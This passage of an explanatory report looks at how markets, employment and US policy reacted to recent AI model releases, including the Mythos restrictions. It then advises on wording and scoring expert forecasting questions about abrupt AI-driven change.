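where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* is their aversion to risk and *σ* is their uncertainty about growth. The term *p* is the yearly chance of an event that would make bonds worthless to their owners, either human extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. If investors expected AI to bring rapid growth, *g* and therefore yields should have risen. If they feared extinction, *p* and yields should also have risen. Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that the fall was "very, very surprising". (The same article states that bond prices fell, an error the pack should not copy.)

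Andrews and Farboodi calculate that changes in uncertainty explain little of the fall. In this model, the rest must come from lower expected growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or both. With *γ* set to 2, the average release would have cut either expected annual growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts to expected annual growth would add up to 1.47 points. Because that total is so large, Andrews and Farboodi turn to models with less restrictive assumptions.

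Some of these models fit much more optimistic beliefs. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI may enrich shareholders while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect lower incomes, so yields fall even as the economy grows faster. In Ricardo Caballero's account, the gains go to wealthy households that save most of them, which raises demand for safe assets. Howard Kung and co-authors argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation. The others remain open, so a respondent can't infer from the fall in yields whether investors expect AI to raise or lower growth.

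*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines Treasury yields around the release of 47 models. Of these, 23 are *open-weight*, which anyone can download and run, and 24 are *closed*, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Relative to trend, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 trading days before it. They were 11 to 15 basis points higher after an open release, though in some robustness checks the rise was not distinguishable from the trend. When both kinds were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

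Open and closed models use similar technology, so if capability alone moved yields, they should have moved in the same direction after both kinds of release. Investors may care more about who will profit from a model, or they may expect open models to prompt more firms to borrow and invest. Björkegren found that the response of yields did not differ consistently with a model's performance, its distance from the frontier or the movement in the Metaculus forecast. The Metaculus result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's, and with so few releases it isn't clear which is right.

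None of these movements would count as a discontinuity. Treasury yields often move by ten basis points in a week for unrelated reasons, and the effect of releases is visible only in averages.

### Share prices

Individual shares have moved far more than bonds. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares market reactions to two releases by Chinese companies. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with unusually low reported costs, on 20 January 2025. Markets reacted a week later, when shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17% in one trading day. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was nearly as capable as the best closed models but not especially cheap, in July 2026. Shares in rival Chinese AI companies fell the most after that release.

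A product launch can have a similar effect without any new model. In early 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its Claude Cowork tool to fields such as law and finance. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion in a week that included six straight days of falls. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports a slight rebound afterwards. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, only after the sell-off had begun. Investors seem to have reacted to seeing abilities that they could already have inferred existing models had.

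| Episode | Period | Index | Hard-hit shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 24–27 January 2025 | S&P 500: −1.5% | Nvidia: −17.0% |
| Claude Cowork plug-ins | One week, early February 2026 | S&P 500 software and services: nearly −5% | Thomson Reuters: −18% in a day |
| Kimi K3 | 15–17 July 2026 | S&P 500: −1.5% | Zhipu AI: −35.1%; MiniMax: −17.1% |
| No specific release | 20 November 2026 | S&P 500: −3.7% | Anthropic: −9.1% |

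The final row belongs in the pack because listing only crashes that followed releases would make releases look more important than they are. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, attribute the November fall to worries about valuations and spending, made worse by the results of the US midterm elections. That fall was more than twice as large as the S&P 500's fall after either Chinese release. Other events could also explain the falls after those releases, since both came during an earnings season and the July one coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore does not treat the falls as estimates of the models' effects.

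A sudden fall in a company's share price is a poor guide to how its business will do. Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 because investors feared that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. But cheaper AI led people to use much more of it, so Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied a broader sample in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measuring how closely each company's shares had moved with growth in AI use. Around releases from leading developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on returns. From January 2024 to April 2026, the gap averaged 0.60% a week, or 0.34% excluding the weeks of major releases. Investors therefore revised much of their view of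 AI's winners and losers between releases.

The overall market can stay flat despite these differences. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear average reaction in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares across the releases they studied. A release that shifts profits from one company to another may barely change the index. An official concerned with financial stability may need a survey question about individual sectors as well as one about the whole market.

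### Young workers

Employment has moved much more slowly than share prices. Using records from the US payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones between late 2022 and the summer of 2025. In *No Widespread Displacement...* (August 2026), the same researchers put the gap between young people in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%.

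The first estimate works out to about 0.4 percentage points a month, which is so slow that it is nearly impossible to attribute to one release. The four laboratories in Andrews and Farboodi's sample released a major model about every three weeks in 2025, so most monthly employment figures covered at least one release. If AI is responsible, the pattern looks like a change in trend for one group of workers, starting around late 2022.

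Other causes could explain part of this pattern. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Many of the most exposed jobs, such as programming, are in the industries that these changes hit hardest. Comparing workers within the same firm reduces this problem, but it can't rule out the effect of a shock that hits junior programmers harder than their colleagues.

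Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, it could rule out average effects on either larger than 1%.

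These findings are compatible if employers hire fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff. Average pay and total employment can then stay almost unchanged for years while young applicants find it harder to get hired. A survey question about the overall unemployment rate would largely miss this, but one about hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations would be more likely to detect it.

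### The official response to Mythos Preview

Governments reacted within days to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April 2026 to selected organisations only. That month the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the largest banks to warn them about the model. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Fed then went at least three months without access to it.

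The White House took longer. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

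A harsher measure came less than two weeks later. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by 13 June the Commerce Department had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The government cited a risk of *jailbreaking*, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026).

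The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed some US companies to use Mythos again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). By 1 July Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 with extra safeguards, including one that passes risky requests to an older model, according to *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026).

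Policy returned to voluntary measures in the autumn. On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

The team can judge whether Mythos Preview caused each response by asking whether it would have happened at about the same time without the model. The April meeting almost certainly would not have, because it came soon after the announcement and was about this particular model. But the officials were reacting to Anthropic's public statements about Mythos as well as to the model's capabilities. If Anthropic had released an equally capable model without a warning, they might have taken weeks to notice.

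The case is weaker for the June order. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the White House's change of course to the April announcement, but the government already had voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had sent Congress a legislative framework for AI in March. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, told CPO Magazine that Mythos had "accelerated" a return to checking models before release. He seems right about the timing, but industry lobbying influenced the order's contents at least as much as Mythos did, and appears to have cut the review period by two-thirds.

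Specialists also disagree about whether the order was an abrupt change. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that worry about Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. They use different baselines. The order was a clear shift from the administration's policy in March, but it restored only part of the mandatory requirement that Trump had revoked in January 2025, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as similar in structure.

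The June shutdown is the clearest case of abrupt policy change, but a jump in capability can't fully explain it. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. Yet *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Preview, including Cisco, kept their access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. If capability had been the only concern, the government would have had nearly as much reason to withdraw Preview from everyone. It must also have cared about who could use the models and how well their safeguards worked.

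The link between Mythos Preview and the autumn commitments is even weaker, because by then companies had released several newer models and officials could also learn from the June shutdown.

The shutdown also shows how much a forecast's outcome can depend on its resolution criteria. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, so the most forceful US action of the year would not have met a criterion that required a public authority to block general release for at least 30 days. It might also have failed because the government barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic chose to shut out everyone else.

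### What smooths the effects and what sharpens them

A new model release does not immediately improve most of what a business needs to use AI. Taboga points out that customers buy a working service, which includes tools, access to their own data, computing capacity and a supplier they can hold liable. Banks and hospitals also need audits and guarantees about how the supplier handles data. Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 within days of its release because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

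Customers also take time to switch suppliers, but they can then move suddenly. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can switch between models fairly easily. Taboga estimates that closed models from four leading US laboratories handled 64% of its traffic in January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% by July 2026, even though their own traffic nearly tripled in the last six months of that period. A survey respondent who extrapolated from the first year would have missed this drop in share. However, OpenRouter carries only about 2% of global AI use, by Borri and colleagues' estimate, and its customers are probably more technical than most.

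Adoption can be sudden partly because many tasks are worth handing to a model only once it is reliable enough. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. At 98% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.8% it succeeds 90% of the time. A company that requires a 90% success rate would reject the 99% model and adopt the 99.8% model, although the two differ by less than one percentage point per step.

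Whether this produces a jump in the whole economy depends on how similar companies' requirements are. If every company requires 90% reliability, they all adopt the third model at once. If their requirements are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, about a fifth adopt the second model and about four-fifths have adopted by the third. Overall adoption then rises more steadily, even though each company's decision is sudden. Experts who agree about a model's reliability may therefore disagree about its effects because they have different employers in mind.

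Abrupt change is more likely in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reports that earlier models could rarely build an attack that let them run any code on a target, whereas Mythos Preview often could. Attackers can use this ability without reorganising a company or getting a regulator's approval. Many organisations also run the same software, so one newly discovered flaw can expose them all at once.

Finding flaws in bulk also creates a problem, because people still have to check and repair them. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models such as Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. If repairs don't speed up as much, the backlog of flaws grows, and an attacker with a similar model can look for the same flaws before they are fixed. The effect varies a lot with the software. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos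 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

How quickly a new model affects the public depends on who has access to it. A developer that upgrades an existing service can give millions of customers a new capability overnight, without their having to change supplier. A restricted release gives defenders time to repair their systems first, as Anthropic intended with Mythos Preview. Regulation can also cut off access abruptly, as it did in June, when customers lost two models at once.

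## Writing the questions

Once all respondents have the same record of past releases, the team can ask them about the next one. The best starting point is the questionnaire that Karger and colleagues used between October 2025 and February 2026. It separates AI capabilities from their economic effects, but several of its questions could miss an abrupt change.

### A survey to adapt

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for how capable AI might be by the end of 2030, with examples from research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. The table gives some of these examples and the average probability that economists assigned to each scenario.

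| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Speeds up work on solar cells or fusion parts | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
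| Economists' probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

A capability counts only if an AI system can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and respondents had to judge for themselves how much regulation or slow adoption would hold AI back.

Respondents then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They gave an unconditional forecast, which took account of everything they believed about AI, and a conditional forecast for each scenario. For the main outcomes, such as GDP growth, they gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, but only a 50th percentile for the other two scenarios. These were the economists' median forecasts:

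| Outcome | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual labour productivity growth, five-year average | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than these figures suggest. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for GDP growth in that scenario were 1.2% and 5.5% for 2030, and 1.0% and 7.0% for 2050.

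The survey also covered six possible US policies:

- retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year
- unemployment benefits worth 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months
- a universal basic income of $1,000 a month
- a "Manhattan Project for AI" costing 0.4% of GDP a year
- a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy use of electricity for AI
- a guaranteed federal job paying at least $15 an hour

Respondents estimated how each policy would affect GDP growth and the labour force, said whether they supported it, and gave the probability that the US would adopt it by the end of 2026. About 72% of economists supported retraining, and 14% supported the job guarantee. Their median probability of adoption ranged from under 1% for the basic income and the job guarantee to 15% for the Manhattan Project.

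The main weakness for a survey about abrupt change is the use of five-year averages. Growth of 3.3% every year gives the same average as four years at 2.5% followed by one at 6.6%, which would be the fastest growth in the US since 1984. The growth questions also cover only 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049, so a jump in 2035 would fall outside both periods. One economist wrote in an answer that growth might surge while firms adopt AI in the early 2040s and slow again before 2045.

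The dates also don't match well, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but the first growth period ends at the start of that year. If the rapid capabilities arrived in mid-2030, they would come too late to affect the growth respondents were forecasting. The 3.3% figure is therefore not a forecast of growth after such capabilities arrive.

The policy questions have a similar gap because respondents estimated the probability of adoption without assuming any AI scenario. Their answers therefore don't show whether they expect governments to react abruptly to a jump in AI capabilities. Many wrote that rapid progress would make these policies more likely in the long run, but the survey didn't measure how much more likely.

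### Five choices in wording a question

If the metric is unclear, respondents will choose their own. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per head in the US and Western Europe over ten years. Olivier Blanchard answered that AI would probably add at least half a point to productivity growth, but "not necessarily output growth". Ricardo Reis also gave a figure for productivity. Income per head can grow more slowly than productivity if people work fewer hours, so neither figure is a direct estimate of growth in income per head.

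The metric should be the quantity that the official's decision depends on, and someone must still be publishing it when the question resolves. When Karger and colleagues asked what share of working hours would involve generative AI, they relied on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and arranged for a panel of experts to pick a substitute if the bank didn't repeat it. The wording also needs checking, since their question on wealth referred to the richest 10% of individuals in one place and of households in another.

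The question also needs to give the size of the change as a number. In the Kent Clark Center poll, Antonio Fatás wrote that the word "substantial" was key, and expected growth to rise only modestly. Reis considered an extra 0.6 to 1.3 points of growth significant. Two economists with identical forecasts could therefore vote differently. Vague wording prevents anyone from checking the answers later. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists vagueness as one reason past long-range forecasts reveal so little about accuracy.

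Quantile forecasts reveal little about extremes. A respondent whose 90th percentile for growth is 5.5% might give any probability from 0 to 10% that growth will exceed 6%. If the official cares about growth above 6%, the team should ask for that probability directly. Asking about two or three thresholds shows how extreme a change the respondent has in mind. It also exposes inconsistent answers, since growth above 6% can't be more likely than growth above 4%.

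Catastrophes need a separate question. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% for GDP growth if human economic activity had ceased. Some entered −100% as their 10th percentile for 2050 because they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so their answers didn't show how bad they thought an ordinary slump could be.

The time window can start on a calendar date or on the day a capability becomes available. Calendar dates are simpler, and every question resolves on schedule. But if the capability arrives a month before the deadline, the economy has almost no time to respond. Starting the window when the capability becomes available gives every model the same time to have an effect. A six-month window makes it easier to link an outcome to a model, while two to five years allow for slow adoption, so asking about more than one window is useful. The wording must also specify whether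 the change has to last until the end of the window. Unemployment could jump by two points and fall back within a year, and a question about only the final month would miss it.

The baseline should be a number too, because experts don't agree on the trend. Karger and colleagues compared nine official and private forecasts of US growth from 2025 to 2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, but the White House budget office expected 2.8%. So "one point above trend" could mean anything from 2.9% to 3.8%. The team should print one baseline in the question and keep it even if official forecasts change later. Some respondents may then stay too close to the printed number, but that is a smaller problem than respondents using different baselines.

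A survey question can name a model or describe a capability. A named model is easy to identify, and respondents may already know its test results. But the developer can delay, rename or split it, and some respondents will forecast how the company will do more than what effects the technology will have. A question about a capability still makes sense if product plans change, because any developer's model could meet the description. The question needs to specify a test for whether a model has the capability, as well as conditions on price, reliability and who can buy access. Naming the model is enough if it is already on sale, but describing a capability is safer if the model is six months away.

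### "If it happens" and "if someone makes it happen"

A conditional question can mean two things. One respondent may imagine learning that a powerful model has appeared, and infer that investment in AI was strong. Another may imagine that someone releases the model while everything else stays the same. Statisticians write the first probability as P(Y | X), the chance of Y given that X has happened, and the second as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone brings X about.

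The two can differ a lot. In this made-up example, investment in AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A powerful new model appears 80% of the time if investment is strong and 20% if it is weak. The table shows the chance of an abrupt rise in productivity growth in each case.

| | Model appears | Model does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Strong investment | 35% | 25% |
| Weak investment | 15% | 5% |

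At either level of investment, the model adds 10 points. But because the model usually appears when investment is strong, the conditional forecasts are further apart:

P(rise | model) = 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 15% = 31%

P(rise | no model) = 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%

The difference is 22 points. If someone instead released or blocked the model regardless of investment, the probabilities would be 25% and 15%, so the effect of the model is 10 points, less than half of that difference.

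An official who will wait to see whether the model appears before preparing needs the 31%, while one deciding whether to delay the model needs the 10-point effect. The team can ask for the effect with a follow-up such as "Now imagine that a fire at the developer's data centre delays this model by two years and no rival offers an equivalent. How would your answer change?" The question uses a fire because it would delay the model for a reason unrelated to the economy. The team can't score the answer, because nobody will observe this imagined outcome, but it shows how much of a conditional forecast the expert attributes to the model.

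This difference affects one of the main results of Karger and colleagues, that rapid progress would eliminate around 10 million jobs by 2050. They subtracted the share of adults in the labour force in the rapid scenario (55.0%) from the share in the slow one (59.2%), and applied the gap of 4.2 points to 270 million adults. This gives about 11 million, which they rounded down. They acknowledge that the gap is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

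The policy questions are closer to causal questions. Respondents had to estimate the effect of each policy in isolation and ignore the political conditions that might lead to it. Without that instruction, a job guarantee could look harmful simply because governments are most likely to introduce one when jobs are scarce.

### How wording has changed the answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap makes little sense if an occupation is a collection of tasks, and it was far larger than the 13-year shift between the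 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question on tasks told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The question on occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to choose later dates.

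The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. A team that asks only about fixed periods may therefore make its experts look more cautious than the other format would. A team can instead give each format to a random half of the respondents and report both results.

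Later panels have changed the method. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. LEAP surveys the same people every month, so a change in the results is more likely to mean that they have changed their minds. It also describes AI progress with concrete examples instead of phrases such as "every task". Karger and colleagues asked mostly about published statistics and let experts correct contradictory answers.

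These changes reduce framing effects but don't remove them. Before respondents gave probabilities for the three scenarios, Karger and colleagues showed them what an earlier group of experts had predicted, including 22.3% for the rapid scenario. This may have pulled some answers towards those predictions.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the answer format. In a 2023 survey by the same institute that runs LEAP, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Many answers about abrupt change will also be small, so the team should test both formats before choosing one.

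### The LEAP reporting error

In its first round, LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched the progress of AI. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, was the first to notice this error.

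A share of votes is not a probability. titotal gives the example of someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%,

which is well above the person's own 23%.

Predicting the share of votes is also difficult because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the same person expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% otherwise, the average share is again 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. LEAP penalised the squared error, which favours 36%, whereas penalising the absolute error would favour 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, especially when the question was three and a half pages long. David Mathers, a superforecaster who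 took part, later admitted he had misread it.

By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The institute defended the question, arguing that researchers will be able to score it in 2030 and that a stubborn respondent can still predict what colleagues will conclude. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but replied that the question can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

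The correction fixed the report, but the data are still ambiguous because nobody knows which question each respondent had in mind. It is better to ask respondents for their own probability first and then ask separately what verdict they expect from the panel, as titotal recommends.

The survey by Karger and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of a panel of experts in 2030. The answers are at least probabilities, but they depend on what respondents think of the panel. If all respondents expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not progress had been rapid, an average answer of 14% for the rapid scenario would mean that they gave rapid progress itself only a 5% chance. Most respondents probably just gave their own view of AI, but the data can't confirm this.

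In a comment on the post, Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents had no slower option. Others thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI has since improved quickly at software, which makes that scenario look less ambitious, but a respondent who expects excellent software and clumsy robots still has no good option. Asking about software and robots separately would solve this, as would adding an option for progress slower than any of the scenarios.

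### Questions that resolve late or never

The team can ask the same people short-term questions to help it decide next year whom to trust, when forecasts for 2050 can't yet be checked. Karger and colleagues asked about US unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth in GDP and productivity during 2026, and the revenue of the leading AI company at the end of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), for a tournament about much longer-term risks.

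Someone who predicts next month's inflation well may still know little about abrupt change. A short-term question is a better proxy for a long-term one if its result would change the long-term forecast. For example, a respondent may give a 10% chance of an abrupt rise in productivity growth by 2030, and a 20% chance that the share of working hours involving AI will double within a year. The respondent would raise the 10% to 30% if the share doubles and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. (These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.) If the revised forecasts were instead 11% and 9.75%, the short-term question would be a poor proxy, because its result would barely change the forecast.

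Some questions, such as whether AI can do most office work, can't be settled by an official statistic. For these, the survey team can name judges in advance and give them written criteria for deciding the answer at the deadline. Another method, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards respondents for predicting the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The team can score responses immediately and never needs to know the outcome, but respondents with unusual knowledge have a reason to hide it and guess the consensus.

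When a yes-or-no question does resolve, the team can use the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a respondent believes that the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

This is lowest when p = q, so respondents do best by reporting what they believe.

Quantile forecasts need a different scoring rule. For a value *x* that the outcome *y* should fall below with probability *τ*, the usual penalty is τ(y − x) if the outcome is above *x* and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is below. If a respondent's 90th percentile for growth is 5.5%, the penalty is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 points, for an outcome of 7.5%, but only 0.2 for an outcome of 3.5%. A respondent who sets the 90th percentile too low will therefore receive a large penalty if growth surges.

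The team can score conditional forecasts only if the condition comes true. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, there is an 86% chance that no forecast for the rapid scenario can be scored, which gives respondents little reason to be careful. Karger and colleagues instead offered prizes for the best written explanations, including ten $500 prizes for experts. The prizes reward effort even if the condition never comes true, and the explanations help the team find out why people disagree.

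### Forecasts that change policy

A ministry that reads a forecast of high unemployment may act to prevent it. If it succeeds, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Respondents who foresee this reaction may lower their forecasts, and the ministry may then see no reason to act.

Suppose that unemployment has a 40% chance of jumping if the government does nothing, and that a retraining programme would halve that chance. Suppose also that the chance of the programme going ahead equals *p*, the published forecast of a jump. The true chance of a jump is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.5*p*). The forecast is accurate only if it equals this, which gives *p* = 1/3. A respondent who says 33% and one who says 40% may therefore agree about the economy and differ only in whether they allow for the government's reaction.

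The ministry needs the 40% because it is deciding whether to act. Questions about economic outcomes should therefore tell respondents to assume that the government adopts no new measures in response to AI. Karger and colleagues did something similar when they asked for growth forecasts with none of their six policies and then with each one alone. The team should also ask for a forecast without this assumption, because it can't score the first forecast if the government does act.

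Forecasts of policy can be self-fulfilling. If a survey reports that most experts expect emergency controls on AI models, lawmakers may find the controls easier to propose. The team can limit this by asking what an authority other than the one that commissioned the survey will do, and by recording whether the policy's supporters cited the results. Respondents who advise the government should say so, since they may know its plans or be able to influence them.

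### A model set of questions

The five questions below are for a survey that closes on 31 January 2027. They are about the US because its statistics are frequent and detailed, but a team elsewhere could substitute its own country.

> **Question 1 (capability).** What is the probability that an AI model at least six months ahead of trend will go on general sale in the United States between 1 February 2027 and 31 January 2028?
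>
> *Resolution.* All scores are taken from the Epoch Capabilities Index as published on 30 April 2028. The trend is a straight line through the scores of the models listed in the appendix, which set records in 2025 and 2026. A model is at least six months ahead if its score is at least the value that the line reaches six months after the model goes on sale. "General sale" means that any US business can buy access without individual approval, for at least 30 days. If the index is no longer available, the three judges named in the appendix will decide.

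> **Question 2: productivity.** Assume that the answer to Question 1 is yes. The start date is the day the first such model goes on sale. What is the probability that US labour productivity will grow by an average of at least 3% a year over the two years from the start date, and what are the probabilities for at least 4% and at least 6%? Now assume that the answer to Question 1 is no, and give the same three probabilities with a start date of 1 August 2027. *Resolution:* The measure is output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The team will compare the quarter containing the start date with the quarter two years later, using the figures on the Bureau's website one year after the later quarter ends. For reference, productivity grew by about 1.9% a year in the first half of the 2020s.

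> **Question 3: young workers.** Under each of the two assumptions in Question 2, what will be the highest unemployment rate among Americans aged 20 to 24 in the two years after the start date given there? For each, give the values that you think this peak has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being below.
>
> *Resolution:* The measure is the three-month average of the seasonally adjusted rate, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release for each month. All three months must fall after the start date.

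> **Question 4: control of AI models.** Under the same two assumptions and start dates, what is the probability that, within one year of the start date, a US federal authority will use a legal power to stop a company from offering an AI model to the general public for at least 14 days?
>
> *Resolution:* The authority must issue a binding order after the start date. An order that bars only some customers counts if the company withdraws the model from everyone to comply. Voluntary delays do not count.

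> **Question 5: support for workers.** What is the probability that, within two years of the start date, a new federal law will take effect that gives extra unemployment benefits or paid retraining to people who lose their jobs to AI or automation, in each of these cases: (a) the answer to Question 1 is no; (b) the answer is yes, but the rate in Question 3 does not rise by 2 points in the first year; (c) the answer is yes, and the rate does rise by 2 points in the first year? To count, the law must name AI or automation as a ground for support, provide at least $10 billion over its first two years according to the Congressional Budget Office, and pass after the survey closes. The baseline for the rise in unemployment is the last three-month average before the start date.

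Question 2 allows for the noise in productivity data. If annual growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each year is independent of the last, chance alone will produce a two-year average of at least 3% about 17% of the time and at least 4% about 3% of the time. A respondent who puts the probability of reaching 4% at only 1% should explain why.

Question 3 uses the highest rate to catch a brief jump. A question about hiring might reveal trouble sooner, but the US publishes no official monthly figure for hiring by both age and occupation. Question 4 is worded so that it would have counted the shutdown of June 2026. Question 5 separates a reaction to new capabilities from a reaction to lost jobs.

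A careless version of Question 2 might read, "Will OpenAI's next model cause a major boost to the economy and jobs soon after its launch?" Almost every part of that wording is flawed.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
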